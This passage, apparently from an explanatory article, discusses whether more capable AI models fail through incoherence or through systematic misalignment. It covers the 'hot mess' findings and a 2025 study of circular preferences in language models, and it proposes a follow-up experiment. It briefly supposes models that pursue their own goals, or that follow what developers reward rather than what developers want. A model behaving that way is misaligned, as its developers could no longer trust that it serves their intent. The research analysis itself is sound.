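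In a summary for Anthropic, the researchers wrote that as tasks get harder, incoherence increasingly dominates models' failures and systematic misalignment contributes less. One of them later agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, and that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts. The researchers also worry about badly chosen training objectives. As models become more capable, both the variance and the bias towards the model's own goal might shrink, which would leave mainly the difference between what developers reward and what they want.

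A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered another reason why people in the survey rated more intelligent things as less coherent. Intelligent things operate in more kinds of environment, and people may mistake the resulting variety in their behavior for incoherence.

### Circular choices in language models

Repeating one task can't reveal whether a model weighs its goals differently in different settings. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied choices instead, as biologists had done with honeybees. They asked language models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and a single set of scores for the outcomes predicted their choices better. This is some of the most direct evidence that greater capability makes agents more clear-cut.

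The study by Mazeika and colleagues has two weaknesses. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. This makes the underlying preferences easier to see but hides cases where the order changed the choice. Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does when working on a task.

If the trend also holds for actions, the directness of training can't explain it, because gradient descent adjusted the small models' decisions as directly as the large ones'. Greater capability could explain it, as the bounded-agent account predicts, but so could the extra training that larger models usually get. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving models of different sizes the same amount of training and comparing how consistently each trades speed against accuracy across many kinds of work.
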